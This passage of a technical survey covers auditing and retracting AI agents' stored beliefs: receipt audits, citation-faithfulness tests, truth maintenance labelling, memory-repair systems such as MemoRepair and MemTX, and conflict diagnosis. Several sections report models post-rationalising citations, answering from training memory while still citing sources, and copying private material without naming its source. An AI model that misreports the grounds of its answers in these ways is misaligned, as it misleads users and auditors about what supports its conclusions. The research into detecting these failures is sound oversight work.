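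If the model reproduces a conclusion with probability p on each independent try, then

P(alive) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

For p = 0.9 this is 0.590 + 0.328, or about 92%. Other values give:

| How often the model reproduces the conclusion | Judged alive | Undecided | Judged dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 25.6% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 52.8% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 62.5% | 18.8% |
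| 10% | 0.05% | 8.1% | 91.9% |

Five tries are enough to tell a firm conclusion from a lost one almost every time. A conclusion that the model reaches half the time is undecided in 62.5% of audits, but in the rest it is classed as firm or lost by chance. Twenty tries with the same thresholds would reduce those chance verdicts to about 1% of audits, but would take four times as much computation. Only 9 of the 82 items were undecided, so the model probably reproduced most conclusions either nearly always or hardly ever.

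The result depends on all the remaining evidence together. If the model still answers "eligible" after the registry lookup is removed, something in that evidence was enough to support the answer, but not necessarily the support set recorded in the receipt.

### Merges, summaries and single sentences

Choudhary made two deletions. One removed every statement from the 61 retracted papers, and the other removed every statement that used a relation judged unsound. The percentages below are shares of the items with a definite verdict:

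| Deletion and item | Items | Receipt right | Leak | Over-withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers: merges | 19 | 68.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Retracted papers: summaries, original receipts | 6 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Retracted papers: summaries, whole-text receipts | 7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retracted papers: single sentences | 61 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsound relation: merges | 26 | 84.6% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
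| Unsound relation: summaries, original receipts | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Unsound relation: summaries, whole-text receipts | 21 | 90.5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Unsound relation: single sentences | 121 | 87.6% | 4.1% | 8.3% |

All the errors in the original summary receipts were leaks. The model no longer reproduced 27 of the 28 summaries, but the receipts would have kept 18 of those 27. Leaks are the harder error to notice because the graph keeps returning the same text.

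Much of the problem came from how the program stored the reasons. The prompt asked for the facts behind each sentence, but the program saved them as one list of alternatives for the whole summary. A set that supported only the first sentence could therefore keep the whole summary in use after every other sentence had lost its evidence. When Choudhary asked instead for sets that each supported the whole summary, the leaks disappeared, mainly because the model rarely offered alternatives. Only 10 of the 59 summaries then had more than one support set, compared with 46 before, so almost any deletion that touched a summary would remove it.

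Giving each sentence its own receipt worked better. Removing only the sentences that failed the audit left at least one sentence in 33 of the 35 affected summaries. Choudhary concludes that "a receipt is trustworthy when it is shaped like the claim it backs". However, the model also wrote shorter sentences, which were easier to justify partly because each one contained less information. It wrote 857 sentences averaging 7 words, compared with 181 averaging 16 before, and 548 of the new ones rested on a single source statement.

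Some of these groups are very small, so Choudhary made ten more random retractions. The leak rate was 18.1% across 238 merges and 41.3% across 109 summaries, which suggests that the original rate of two thirds for summaries was somewhat high. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the same 82 items and agreed with Sonnet on more than 90% of those with a verdict. On a second graph, built from 150 US Supreme Court opinions, merge receipts were right 80.0% and 76.2% of the time under the two kinds of deletion. Summary receipts were right 43.8% and 12.5% of the time, and every error was again a leak.

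When Opus built the cancer graph itself, the leak rate for its summary receipts was much lower after the retractions, at 8.3%, but still 50.0% after the unsound relation was removed. Merges therefore seem to rank above summaries fairly consistently, but the error rates vary. All the models came from one company and no graph covered more than 300 documents, so a company should run the audit on its own agent before trusting any kind of receipt.

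### Why rebuilding the graph does not settle the matter

Auditors need receipts because rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers and looking for changes would mostly show random variation. In Choudhary's test, two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248 items.

The second number is smaller than the first, presumably because the program saved the model's answers and reused them whenever the prompt was the same. An agent that saves its decisions can therefore rebuild with less noise, but the saved decisions do not show what each one depended on.

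The saved answers also caused a failure that no audit of reasons would have found. The program stored a usage-limit message as if it were the model's answer, then reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two builds extracted nothing, and a simple check for empty graphs caught the error. Re-derivation would have graded decisions based on that message like any others.

Receipts made up about a quarter of the model's output during the graph's construction and cost roughly $0.30 in total. Working out what a deletion affects then takes between 1 and 21 milliseconds and no model calls. The audit takes 410 model calls, five for each of 82 items, but Choudhary proposes running it only once for each model, prompt and kind of item.

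To measure the benefit, Choudhary ran 300 keyword searches and counted how many returned a dead item among the first ten results:

| Cleanup method | After the retractions | After removing the unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the directly extracted facts, as current systems do | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Trust every receipt | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Trust merge receipts, remove every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

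Deleting everything that had any link to the withdrawn material brought the figure to zero and reduced recall, the share of valid results that the searches still found, by at most 1.6 percentage points. Knowing the alternatives therefore preserved only a little recall on this test. It would help more for an agent that cannot easily collect its evidence again.

### "The model would still conclude it" and "the sources support it"

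Suppose both of the supplier's certificates turn out to concern another company. An auditor deletes them and asks the agent again five times. If the supplier is well known, the model may answer "certified" every time because of something it learned in training. The audit then treats the belief as still justified, although no remaining source supports it.

Choudhary calls the property that the audit measures *liveness* and the other one *source-groundedness*. Liveness is useful for maintenance, because it describes the graph that the model would have built if the bad source had never existed. Groundedness is what an auditor needs when asking on what grounds an agent believes something. The two can come apart in both directions:

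| | Remaining sources support the belief | Remaining sources do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model still concludes it | Keep the belief | Blind spot: the model fills the gap from training |
| Model no longer concludes it | The model has overlooked good evidence | Withdraw the belief |

Changing the prompt did not remove the blind spot. Choudhary expected that hiding the earlier conclusion would make the model less likely to repeat it. Instead, when asked openly whether two names meant the same thing, both Sonnet and Opus called more merges alive. With Sonnet as judge, the over-withdrawal rate for merge receipts rose from 10.5% to 26.3% after the retractions and from 3.8% to 22.2% after the unsound relation was removed. Choudhary attributes this to the models relying on how the names looked and on prior knowledge.

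Researchers had already drawn a similar distinction for citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and causally affected it. A model can generate an answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever document agrees. They call this post-rationalisation.

A better way to catch this is to change the evidence instead of deleting it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. They counted an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false number and from the model's memory if it gave the original. By this test, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers with a clear result came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models,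 89% to 100% of those answers still had a citation. A standard checker that compares each claim with the passages did no better than chance at picking them out.

Deleting passages can mislead an auditor about whether a model uses them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of 425 answers with no passages at all, so an audit by deletion would probably have found that those answers survived. Yet when Abbas and colleagues altered the passages, the model followed the false value in 191 of the 220, so it was using the passages even though it could answer without them. For the supplier, the auditor could change "certified" to "suspended" in a copy of both documents and see whether "eligible" disappears.

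The altered value has to be believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer 4.6% of the time, but when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it did so 16.3% of the time. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the false value but added that the source seemed wrong. Current frontier models probably detect false values even more often. Every copy of the value must change too. An early version of the experiment left the original in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

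Invented facts avoid the problem because a model cannot have learned them in training. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 invented secrets in long conversations and marked every support set for each secret, meaning every smallest combination of messages that revealed it. No model could answer the questions without the memory store, so a correct answer after a deletion showed that the remaining records supported it. With the messages that stated a secret directly deleted, models could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets from the remaining evidence. Each secret had 15.7 support sets on average, about twice the number that Choudhary's receipts can hold. Zhang and colleagues designed the secrets to be hard to erase, so ordinary beliefs may have fewer.

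### Other ways to intervene on a stated reason

An auditor can also test whether a citation follows the meaning of a source or only its wording. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about the actor. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Across four sets of questions, the citation moved in 10.7% of cases, and models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers did no better.

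The copied words, "Heath Ledger plays the", partly state the answer, so a moved citation does not prove that the original one was false. Khan and Bhuyan's control, which runs the test without the copied words, is more widely useful. In one version of the test, models cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but they cited the unaltered passage every time, because the test had selected passages that they already cited. The high rate is therefore not evidence that the copied words attracted the citations, and an auditor should always run the unaltered case as well.

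For structured records, the closest test is to edit the record and see whether the conclusion changes to match. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models on four tasks where a fixed rule determines the right answer. In one, the model marks each item of a grading rubric true or false and then adds up the score. The models' answers usually matched their own rubrics, checklists or traces on the tasks they handled better, but often stayed the same after the record was edited. On three of the four tasks, the answer matched the record before the edit but not after it in 18 to 23 percent of cases.

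Larger models did not reliably do better. When the largest Qwen model predicted the output of short programs, its answer matched its written trace 74% of the time, but only 16% of cases stayed consistent after an edit to the trace. The model could work out the answer from the program and ignore the trace. The models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. This is discouraging for attempts to fix an agent by correcting its notes.

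The gap nearly vanished when the model passed the record to a tool that calculated the answer. This classical division of labour ensures that the conclusion follows from the record, but the record itself can still be false.

Testing every source separately soon takes a lot of computation. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removes one document at a time, which takes eleven runs for a question with ten documents, so its evaluation of 7,405 questions omits this step. In the paper's one worked example, the citations passed an ordinary check even though removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the output.

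### What a human check would add

Human reviewers can judge whether the remaining sources support the belief, which re-derivation leaves open. Choudhary has published a form for such a check but has not yet run the check. The reviewers would need to see each conclusion with only the remaining sources, without the receipt or the model's verdict. Their answers would sort the items into the four cells of the table above.

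A second model is a weak check on recorded reasons. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports on 400 memories that agents had written from past conversations. In nearly 60% of the cases where the attached citations looked insufficient, a wider search of the history found the missing support, so incomplete citations do not mean that a belief is baseless. Between 17% and 21% of the memories remained unsupported after that search. Some of these combined true facts into a stronger claim. For example, a user moved to Boston and got a new job there, but the memory said that the user moved *because of* the job. The models that checked memories before storage let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones.

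People sometimes disagree with each other too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank AI-written research reports by overall quality, and the experts agreed with one another 55% of the time. They conclude that to judge a particular quality reliably, reviewers must be experts and must be asked about that quality separately. A reviewer of an agent's beliefs should therefore judge only whether the surviving sources support each belief, not whether it looks right overall.

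Reviewers can also misjudge whether the model used a source. Three people judged 120 of Abbas and colleagues' cases, and their majority verdict matched the result of the substitution test 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, they attributed the answer to the model's memory although the model had reported the altered value. A plainly false answer looks like the model's own mistake, even when the model copied it from the passage. An auditor therefore needs people to judge whether a source supports the answer, and altered sources to test whether the model used it.

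Checking a whole memory store by hand is rarely realistic. Zhang and colleagues spent at least twelve hours on each of their 15 conversations, even though they had designed the evidence themselves. Reviewing the 82 items in Choudhary's audit would take far less work. If time is short, reviewers should start with the conclusions that the model still reaches after the deletion, because those stay in use.

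## Withdrawing what rested on a false belief

Once an auditor knows that a recorded belief is false, a program can follow the recorded justifications to find the other beliefs that should be withdrawn. It doesn't need to consult a language model. Doyle described the procedure informally in the 1970s, but explained only how to add a justification. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, restated the procedure precisely and added how to remove one, which is the operation an auditor needs most.

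### The labelling procedure

For each belief that is *in*, the program stores its *current support*, the one justification it is relying on at the moment, even if the belief has others. For each belief that is *out*, it stores what makes each of the justifications fail. To withdraw an assumption, the program does the following:

1. Mark the assumption *out*.
2. Mark as *unsettled* every belief whose current support used that assumption, directly or through other beliefs.
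3. For each unsettled belief, look for a valid justification, meaning one whose inlist is all *in* and whose outlist is all *out*. If there is one, label the belief *in* and make that justification its current support. If every justification has failed, label it *out*. Each new label may settle other beliefs, so repeat until nothing changes.
4. If any beliefs are still unsettled, choose labels for them by treating the other unsettled beliefs as *out*, and go back if a later label conflicts with that choice.

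Temple University's course notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* call this retracting an assumption. An auditor can enable the assumption again later.

In the supplier example, the registry lookup A came first, so "eligible" starts with A as its current support. The labels change as follows:

| Belief | At the start | While A is being withdrawn | After A fails | After B fails too |
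|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: registry lookup | in | out | out | out |
| B: inspection report | in | in | in | out |
| C: delivery email | in | in | in | in |
| Eligible | in, because of A | unsettled | in, because of B | out |
| On time | in, because of C | in | in, because of C | in, because of C |
| Choose this supplier | in | unsettled | in | out |
| Order drafted | in | unsettled | in | out |

When A fails, three beliefs become unsettled. The program then finds the second justification for "eligible", and the choice and the order follow from it as before. In the end, only A's label has changed. If B had failed first, the program would have had even less to do, because no belief relied on B at the time.

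When both fail, "eligible" has no valid justification left. The choice depends on "eligible", and the order depends on the choice, so all three go *out*. "On time" never becomes unsettled because it rests on the email.

### Summaries that cite each other

An agent that runs for weeks writes summaries of its own summaries. Suppose it records the 1 March delivery date in a project summary, citing the email. It then writes a weekly report from the project summary, and the next time it revises the project summary, it cites the weekly report. The record now contains a loop:

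- C supports the project summary.
- The project summary supports the weekly report.
- The weekly report supports the project summary.

The email then turns out to be a forgery. A program that checked only whether each belief still had a justification whose members were *in* would keep both summaries indefinitely, because each supports the other. An auditor could easily miss this error, since both documents cite a source that appears valid.

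To rule out such loops, Beck requires that the beliefs that are *in* can be ordered n₁, n₂, …, nₖ so that each has a valid justification whose inlist contains only earlier beliefs. The two summaries can't be ordered this way because each depends on the other. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) states the condition using trees of reasons. If Q appears in the tree for P, then P must not appear in the tree for Q.

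Doyle's procedure passes this test because it marks both summaries as unsettled before it looks for new support. Neither can then serve as support for the other in step 3, and both go *out* in step 4.

### Defaults can bring beliefs back

With defaults, withdrawing one belief can restore another. *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Mason, 1992) illustrates defaults with Opus, a bird presumed to fly unless there is reason to think otherwise. When someone pushes Opus into the Grand Canyon, the program infers that he survives. When it later receives the information that Opus is a penguin, both "Opus flies" and "Opus lives" go *out*.

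In the supplier example, the agent marks "on time" *out* when it is told that the supplier missed a date. If it then learns that the late delivery was another company's, it withdraws the belief that the supplier missed a date, and "on time" comes back *in*. A program that could only remove beliefs would leave "on time" *out*, which would be an over-withdrawal.

Some sets of defaults have no stable labelling at all. Suppose an agent's record contains these two justifications:

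- An order is needed, as long as the agent does not believe that the parts are on order.
- The parts are on order, because an order was needed.

If "needed" is *in*, then "on order" is *in*, which puts "needed" *out*. "On order" then loses its support and goes *out*, so "needed" comes back *in*. Beck shows that on a pair like this, Doyle's procedure keeps resetting both beliefs and never stops. Mason gives a loop of three beliefs with the same result. If a belief's only justification is its own absence, the procedure stops but wrongly labels the belief *in* and records it as its own support.

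The loop in the ordering example arises because the record leaves out dates. An order was needed on Monday and no longer needed on Tuesday, so dating the two beliefs removes the loop. Beck also found that the procedure can run forever even when a good labelling exists, if it keeps taking the beliefs in an unlucky sequence, and that shuffling the sequence solves this.

### How long relabelling takes

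Without defaults, relabelling is fast. McAllester reports that propagating labels takes time proportional to the total length of the recorded justifications. Doyle's worst case was instead cubic in the number of beliefs, and a few beliefs can have many justifications.

Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that, with defaults, deciding whether an acceptable labelling exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. According to Beck, the problem remains NP-complete even when the program already has an acceptable labelling and adds only one justification.

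An agent's memory store can avoid this problem, because the hard cases all involve a loop of reasons that passes through an outlist. Without such loops, the program can settle the beliefs in order of dependence, in time proportional to the length of the record. A store could therefore check each new justification and flag any that would complete such a loop.

### Withdrawing first and rebuilding later

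Doyle's procedure suits short statements whose wording stays the same whichever justification supports them. But much of an agent's memory consists of summaries, saved tool results and reusable procedures, whose text includes material from their sources. If a summary describes the supplier as "certified by the registry and the inspectors", it needs rewriting when the registry lookup fails, even though the inspection report is still valid.

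In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) designed a system for this kind of memory. When someone deletes or corrects a source, or when a tool's interface changes, MemoRepair first withdraws everything the source influenced. It then tries to rebuild those items from what is still valid, and uses a new version only if it passes checks. Because its links record only that one item influenced another, it cannot keep a belief in use when a second justification still supports it. If only A failed, "eligible", the choice and the order would all be unavailable until the system had rebuilt them.

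Rebuilding takes computation, so the system selects which items are worth it. Let xᵢ be 1 if it rebuilds item i and 0 if not, let wᵢ be the item's value and cᵢ its cost, and let λ be the weight given to cost. The system then maximises

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

on the condition that it never rebuilds an item without also rebuilding the withdrawn items that it needs. Suppose the net values (w − λc) are −1 for a note on eligibility, −1 for a comparison of suppliers and +3 for an order template that needs both. Judged separately, the first two are not worth rebuilding, and the third is then impossible. Together the three are worth +1, so the system rebuilds them all. It finds the best selection by turning the problem into a minimum cut, a standard network problem that computers can solve exactly and quickly.

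Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, including Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti, on records of agents calling tools and working over many sessions. In the existing systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed available after the source failed, and at least 92.4% of later actions used invalidated information. Both figures were zero with MemoRepair.

The zero follows from the design. If every link is on record, a system that withdraws everything reachable from the false item has no leaks, and a version that rebuilt nothing also scored zero. The experiment therefore mainly tests how much the system can put back:

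| Records and event | Rebuilt by MemoRepair | Rebuilt by trying every item | MemoRepair's cost relative to trying every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: source deleted | 22.4% | 24.6% | 61% |
| Tool use: source corrected | 45.1% | 48.8% | 57% |
| Tool use: interface changed | 36.5% | 38.7% | 66% |
| Many sessions: source deleted | 5.1% | 5.5% | 62% |
| Many sessions: source corrected | 33.1% | 35.6% | 76% |
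| Many sessions: interface changed | 17.0% | 18.4% | 64% |

The percentages exclude items that the system had already marked for removal. The selection recovers over 90% of what trying every item would recover, with much less effort. But even trying every item left more than half of the items out of use. An agent with this system is safe from old information but loses much of what it had learned.

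The study does not show whether that trade improves an agent's work. Its task score is a formula that deducts one point for each affected item without a valid replacement and another half point if the old version is still available, so withdrawing an affected item always scores higher than leaving it in place.

A rebuilt item also needs more than one kind of check. Checking only its format had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only its performance on tasks had a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks had no false passes.

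### What a few missing links do

The guarantee fails quickly when links are missing. Zhao and colleagues deleted a small share of them at random:

| Links deleted | Affected items still in use | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column is the chance of losing at least one link in a chain of 19 when a share p of links is deleted. The close match suggests that a typical affected item behaved as if its withdrawal depended on all 19 links being present. Tether did far better with 5% of its links missing, probably in part because its chains were shorter. An agent whose memory contains longer chains needs a more complete record of reasons.

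### Four labels instead of two

PACMI, the system by Wang and colleagues, is less drastic than MemoRepair because it ranks memories instead of removing them. It uses four labels. In the hotel example, the old memory is superseded, the claim it supported needs verification, the decision is historical only, and the memory with no link to the old one is active. If two paths lead to the same memory, it gets the more severe label. "Eligible" would therefore need verification if the registry lookup failed, despite the inspection report. The benchmark has no case in which a belief should survive the loss of one reason, so PACMI's rate of over-withdrawal is unknown.

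PACMI keeps old versions in the store. An auditor trying to find out why an order went ahead in February needs to know what the agent believed at the time. PACMI answered all the questions about the past correctly, while a rival method that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of them correctly.

Passing the labels on to dependent memories had a surprisingly small effect on answers. The full system made 3 errors on 300 questions, and a version without this step made 11. The two versions never failed on the same question, so their 14 errors fell on 14 different questions. If the step made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur 5.7% of the time (p = 0.0574), just missing the usual 5% threshold for significance. A separate check, which warns the model when a question assumes an outdated fact, had a much larger effect. Removing it raised the errors on such questions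 from 3 to 50 out of 100.

Tether, by contrast, prevented nearly all unsafe publications. The difference is probably due to what the model was shown. Each PACMI case has six old memories, and the model was shown five entries, which included the new evidence 98.7% of the time, so it could usually work out the consequence itself. In Tether's tests, the failure had often been reported many sessions earlier, and the model was not shown that report. Withdrawal is most useful when the agent will act without seeing the evidence that the old belief is false.

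### Holding beliefs back before they reach an action

MemoRepair and PACMI respond after a false belief has spread. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also try to stop an agent from acting on it. Their system separates storing a statement from relying on it, much as a database separates writing a change from committing it.

A new belief begins as tentative, and other agents do not normally see it. Before committing it, the system checks that the writer is confident enough or the source authoritative enough, that the belief has not expired, that it does not conflict with a newer or more authoritative belief, and that nothing it derives from is awaiting withdrawal. While tentative beliefs are pending, the system blocks irreversible actions such as refunds and outgoing emails. The supplier agent would have to commit or drop "eligible" before it could send the order.

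If someone later revokes a committed belief, the system follows the links to everything derived from it and handles each item by type:

| Derived item | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it permanently |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Sets it aside for rebuilding |
| Reversible action | Logs that someone should reverse it |
| Irreversible action | Logs it as an effect that has escaped |

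Revocation is permanent, so if A failed, the agent would lose "eligible" and have to derive it again from B. Doyle's system kept a belief when another recorded justification still held. None of these three systems does this, though the support sets in Choudhary's receipts would give them the information to do so.

Li and colleagues used a checker to run the program through every sequence of up to ten operations on small stores, with at most four records and three simultaneous transactions. In the 5,530,160 distinct states it reached, no committed belief survived the revocation of something it derived from, and no irreversible action got past the gate. The checking also exposed a bug that left some derived beliefs in use after a transaction was cancelled. These results cover only the record keeping, and hold only if the links are correct.

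With language models in control, they ran 90 cases containing faults such as polluted tool results and outdated updates, including 30 controls in which the agent should simply do its job. A further 56 cases combined several faults. The closest rival was their own reimplementation of a system called Cordon, with and without the withdrawal of derived beliefs:

| Model | MemTX | Cordon with withdrawal | Cordon | MemTX, harder cases | Cordon with withdrawal, harder cases |
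|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 66.7% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 39.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 65.6% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

### Will stronger models make withdrawal unnecessary?

A sufficiently capable model might notice for itself that an old belief no longer holds, which would make this machinery unnecessary. The result for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the table, seems to support this, because MemTX's lead disappears on the main cases. The 2.2-point difference in Cordon's favour is not statistically significant.

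However, the version of Cordon that tied with MemTX also withdraws derived beliefs. Without withdrawal it scored 62.2%, so withdrawal added 15.6 points on GPT-5.5. It added 10.0 to 16.6 points on the four weaker models, so there is no sign that the benefit shrinks as models improve. The tie shows only that MemTX's other protections helped GPT-5.5 less on the main cases. On the harder cases, MemTX led again by 16 points. In a separate set of 24 refund episodes, GPT-5.5 took no irreversible action on a wrong value with MemTX, but with the tied version of Cordon it did so in a quarter of them.

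This fits the case of the revoked signing key, where a stronger model would not have helped because the agent had retrieved nothing about the key. A stronger model can help by making better use of contrary evidence in its context, as in PACMI's tests, and by keeping better records, as Tether's results across models suggest. An agent that can easily recheck everything before acting may not need withdrawal.

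These numbers have weaknesses. Li and colleagues wrote the cases to contain exactly the faults that MemTX addresses, and GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model. GPT-5.5 also scored 20 points below the small Qwen3-8B with MemTX on the main cases, which is hard to explain if the suite measures judgement. The suite may partly measure how well a model follows MemTX's steps for committing and revoking.

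### What withdrawal cannot undo

Changing a label affects only what the agent relies on next. If the supplier agent has already sent its order, labeling "eligible" *out* does not cancel that order, nor would it reverse a payment or recall an email.

Applied literally, the labelling procedure creates a new error here. It marks "order drafted" *out* along with the choice of supplier, so the agent stops believing in a draft that still exists. The record should separate the belief that this order should go ahead from the observation that a draft exists in the purchasing system. The belief derives from the choice of supplier and should go *out* with it, while the observation should stay *in* until someone cancels the draft.

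MemTX comes close to this by giving actions their own type of record, but its log entry does not cancel anything. It also classifies each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, although a refund that the company could stop today may have settled by tomorrow. When Li and colleagues replaced the type-specific handling with plain revocation, task success stayed essentially the same, but they lost the list of actions that someone still had to reverse, which is the part an auditor would want most.

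Beliefs in a model's weights also remain after the memory store is repaired. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a model that had learned from tool records that later became invalid. Repairing the store removed all the outdated items from use, but the model suppressed only 12.5% of the invalid material it had learned, compared with 8.7% before the repair. Retraining methods designed to make a model forget raised that figure to about 86%, but when they were used without the store repair, 83.4% of actions still used outdated information.

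A program cannot withdraw a conclusion if nobody recorded where it came from. In one group of MemTX's harder cases, an agent copies private material into a shared summary and then acts on it. Every model failed all of these cases with each of the nine memory systems. GPT-5.5 copied the material without naming its source, so the memory system had no link to follow.

A withdrawn belief can also return. In another group, the system correctly rejected an outdated update, but the agent submitted it again. The second attempt began after the newer value had arrived, so the system no longer classified the update as late. With three of the five models, none of the nine systems kept the outdated value out. After a withdrawal, an auditor should search the store for new records that make the same statement, including any that cite no source.

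## Finding which assumption is at fault

The withdrawal procedure starts from a belief that the auditor already knows to be false. In many audits, however, two beliefs conflict and nobody knows which one is wrong. Suppose an official at the certification body writes that the supplier is not certified. Call this message assumption F. The registry lookup (A) and the inspection report (B) still list the supplier as certified. The agent may order from an uncertified supplier if it drops F, or lose a good one if it drops A and B.

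### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

Stallman and Sussman's alternative to chronological backtracking, known as dependency-directed backtracking, uses the recorded justifications to find the suspects. In the supplier case, the reasoner records F as support for "not eligible". It then adds a justification stating that "eligible" and "not eligible" together support a special belief, "contradiction". Whenever "contradiction" comes *in*, the program does the following:

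1. Follow the current support of "contradiction" back to the assumptions beneath it.
2. Store those assumptions as a conflict set, meaning a set of assumptions that cannot all be true.
3. Withdraw one of them and relabel the beliefs that depended on it.
4. If "contradiction" is still *in*, start again.

The trace does not show which assumption to withdraw in step 3. In Temple University's course notes, the reasoner or the user chooses.

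"Eligible" currently relies on A, so the program's first trace produces the conflict set {A, F}. Suppose the program withdraws A. "Eligible" then relies on B instead, the contradiction returns, and the next trace produces {B, F}. If the program then withdraws F, the contradiction disappears. Withdrawing F alone would have been enough, but A is still *out*, so the program has to check its stored conflict sets and restore A. It never considers the delivery email C, because no trace from the contradiction reaches C.

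### Keeping every support set

de Kleer's assumption-based system avoids this trial and error by storing all the support sets of every belief. To compute them for a derived belief, the program takes each of its justifications, picks one support set for every member of the inlist, and merges the sets it picked. It does this for every possible choice and then discards any result that contains another.

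"Choose this supplier" needs "eligible", which has the support sets {A} and {B}, and "on time", which has {C}. Merging gives {A, C} and {B, C}. The full list is:

| Belief | Support sets |
|---|---|
| Eligible | {A}, {B} |
| On time | {C} |
| Choose this supplier | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Order drafted | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Not eligible | {F} |
| Contradiction | {A, F}, {B, F} |

The support sets of "contradiction" are the conflict sets, so the program finds both at once without withdrawing anything.

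It then deletes every support set that contains a conflict set. None of the other sets above contains one, so they all stay. If the agent had also written a supplier profile that relied on both the registry entry and the official's message, the profile's only support set would be {A, F}, and deleting it would leave the profile with no consistent support. Lecture slides from TU Wien give the conditions for the finished list. Each set must be consistent and imply the belief, and no set may contain another. The list must also be complete, meaning that any consistent set of assumptions that implies the belief contains one of the listed sets.

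Each assumption can be believed or not, so n assumptions allow 2ⁿ combinations. The four here allow 16, and the two conflict sets rule out six of them. Twenty assumptions allow more than a million combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. The program can skip most of these, because any combination that contains a conflict set is also inconsistent, and any combination that contains a support set adds nothing new.

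Even so, the lists can become very long. If a plan needs ten facts and each has two independent sources, the plan has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 support sets, none of them redundant. The method works well for circuits because most components interact with only a few others. Nobody has shown that the notes of a long-running agent are as loosely connected, so an engineer may need to cap the number of sets, as Choudhary did with receipts.

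### From conflict sets to explanations

A set of assumptions explains the conflict if their being false would account for every conflict set. It must therefore share at least one member with each conflict set, which makes it a *hitting set*. Raymond Reiter proved in 1987 that the possible diagnoses of a faulty system are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflict sets, meaning those that would stop being hitting sets if any member were removed.

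For the supplier, a program can start with {A, F} and try each member. F also appears in {B, F}, so {F} is an explanation. A doesn't appear in {B, F}, so the program has to add a member of that set. Adding B gives {A, B}, a second explanation. Adding F gives {A, F}, which the program discards because F alone was enough. So either the official is wrong, or both the registry and the inspection report are. Neither explanation involves C, so the agent can keep relying on "on time" while the auditor investigates.

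de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, applied the same idea to electronic circuits, using the assumption-based system to find the conflict sets. Their example has three multipliers and two adders. One output should have been 12 but measured 10, while the other was 12 as expected. The five components allow 32 combinations of faults. The wrong output yields one conflict set, and the correct output yields another, because with the first output at 10, most of the circuit working properly would have made the second output 10 as well. Together they leave four smallest explanations, two with a single faulty component and two with a pair. An auditor can use agreement in the same way, since a source that confirms one belief may count against another.

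Reiter's published search procedure could miss explanations. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, give an example with two smallest hitting sets, but the procedure finds only one. The error can arise when one conflict set contains another, because the procedure may delete a branch after discarding a duplicate of it. This matters for agents because a language model that lists the beliefs involved in a conflict will probably include some that are not needed to produce it, and the uncorrected procedure might then miss a source that is at fault.

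### How likely each explanation is

The smaller explanation isn't always the likelier one. Suppose that past experience puts the chance of error at 5% for A, 10% for B and 2% for F, and that the errors are independent. The conflict rules out every case in which F is right and at least one of A and B is right too. The remaining cases are:

- F is wrong, whatever the state of A and B: 0.02
- F is right, and A and B are both wrong: 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0049

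These add up to 0.0249, so the probability that F is at fault is

0.02 / 0.0249 ≈ 0.80

The official is the most reliable of the three sources but is still probably wrong, because the alternative requires two errors at once.

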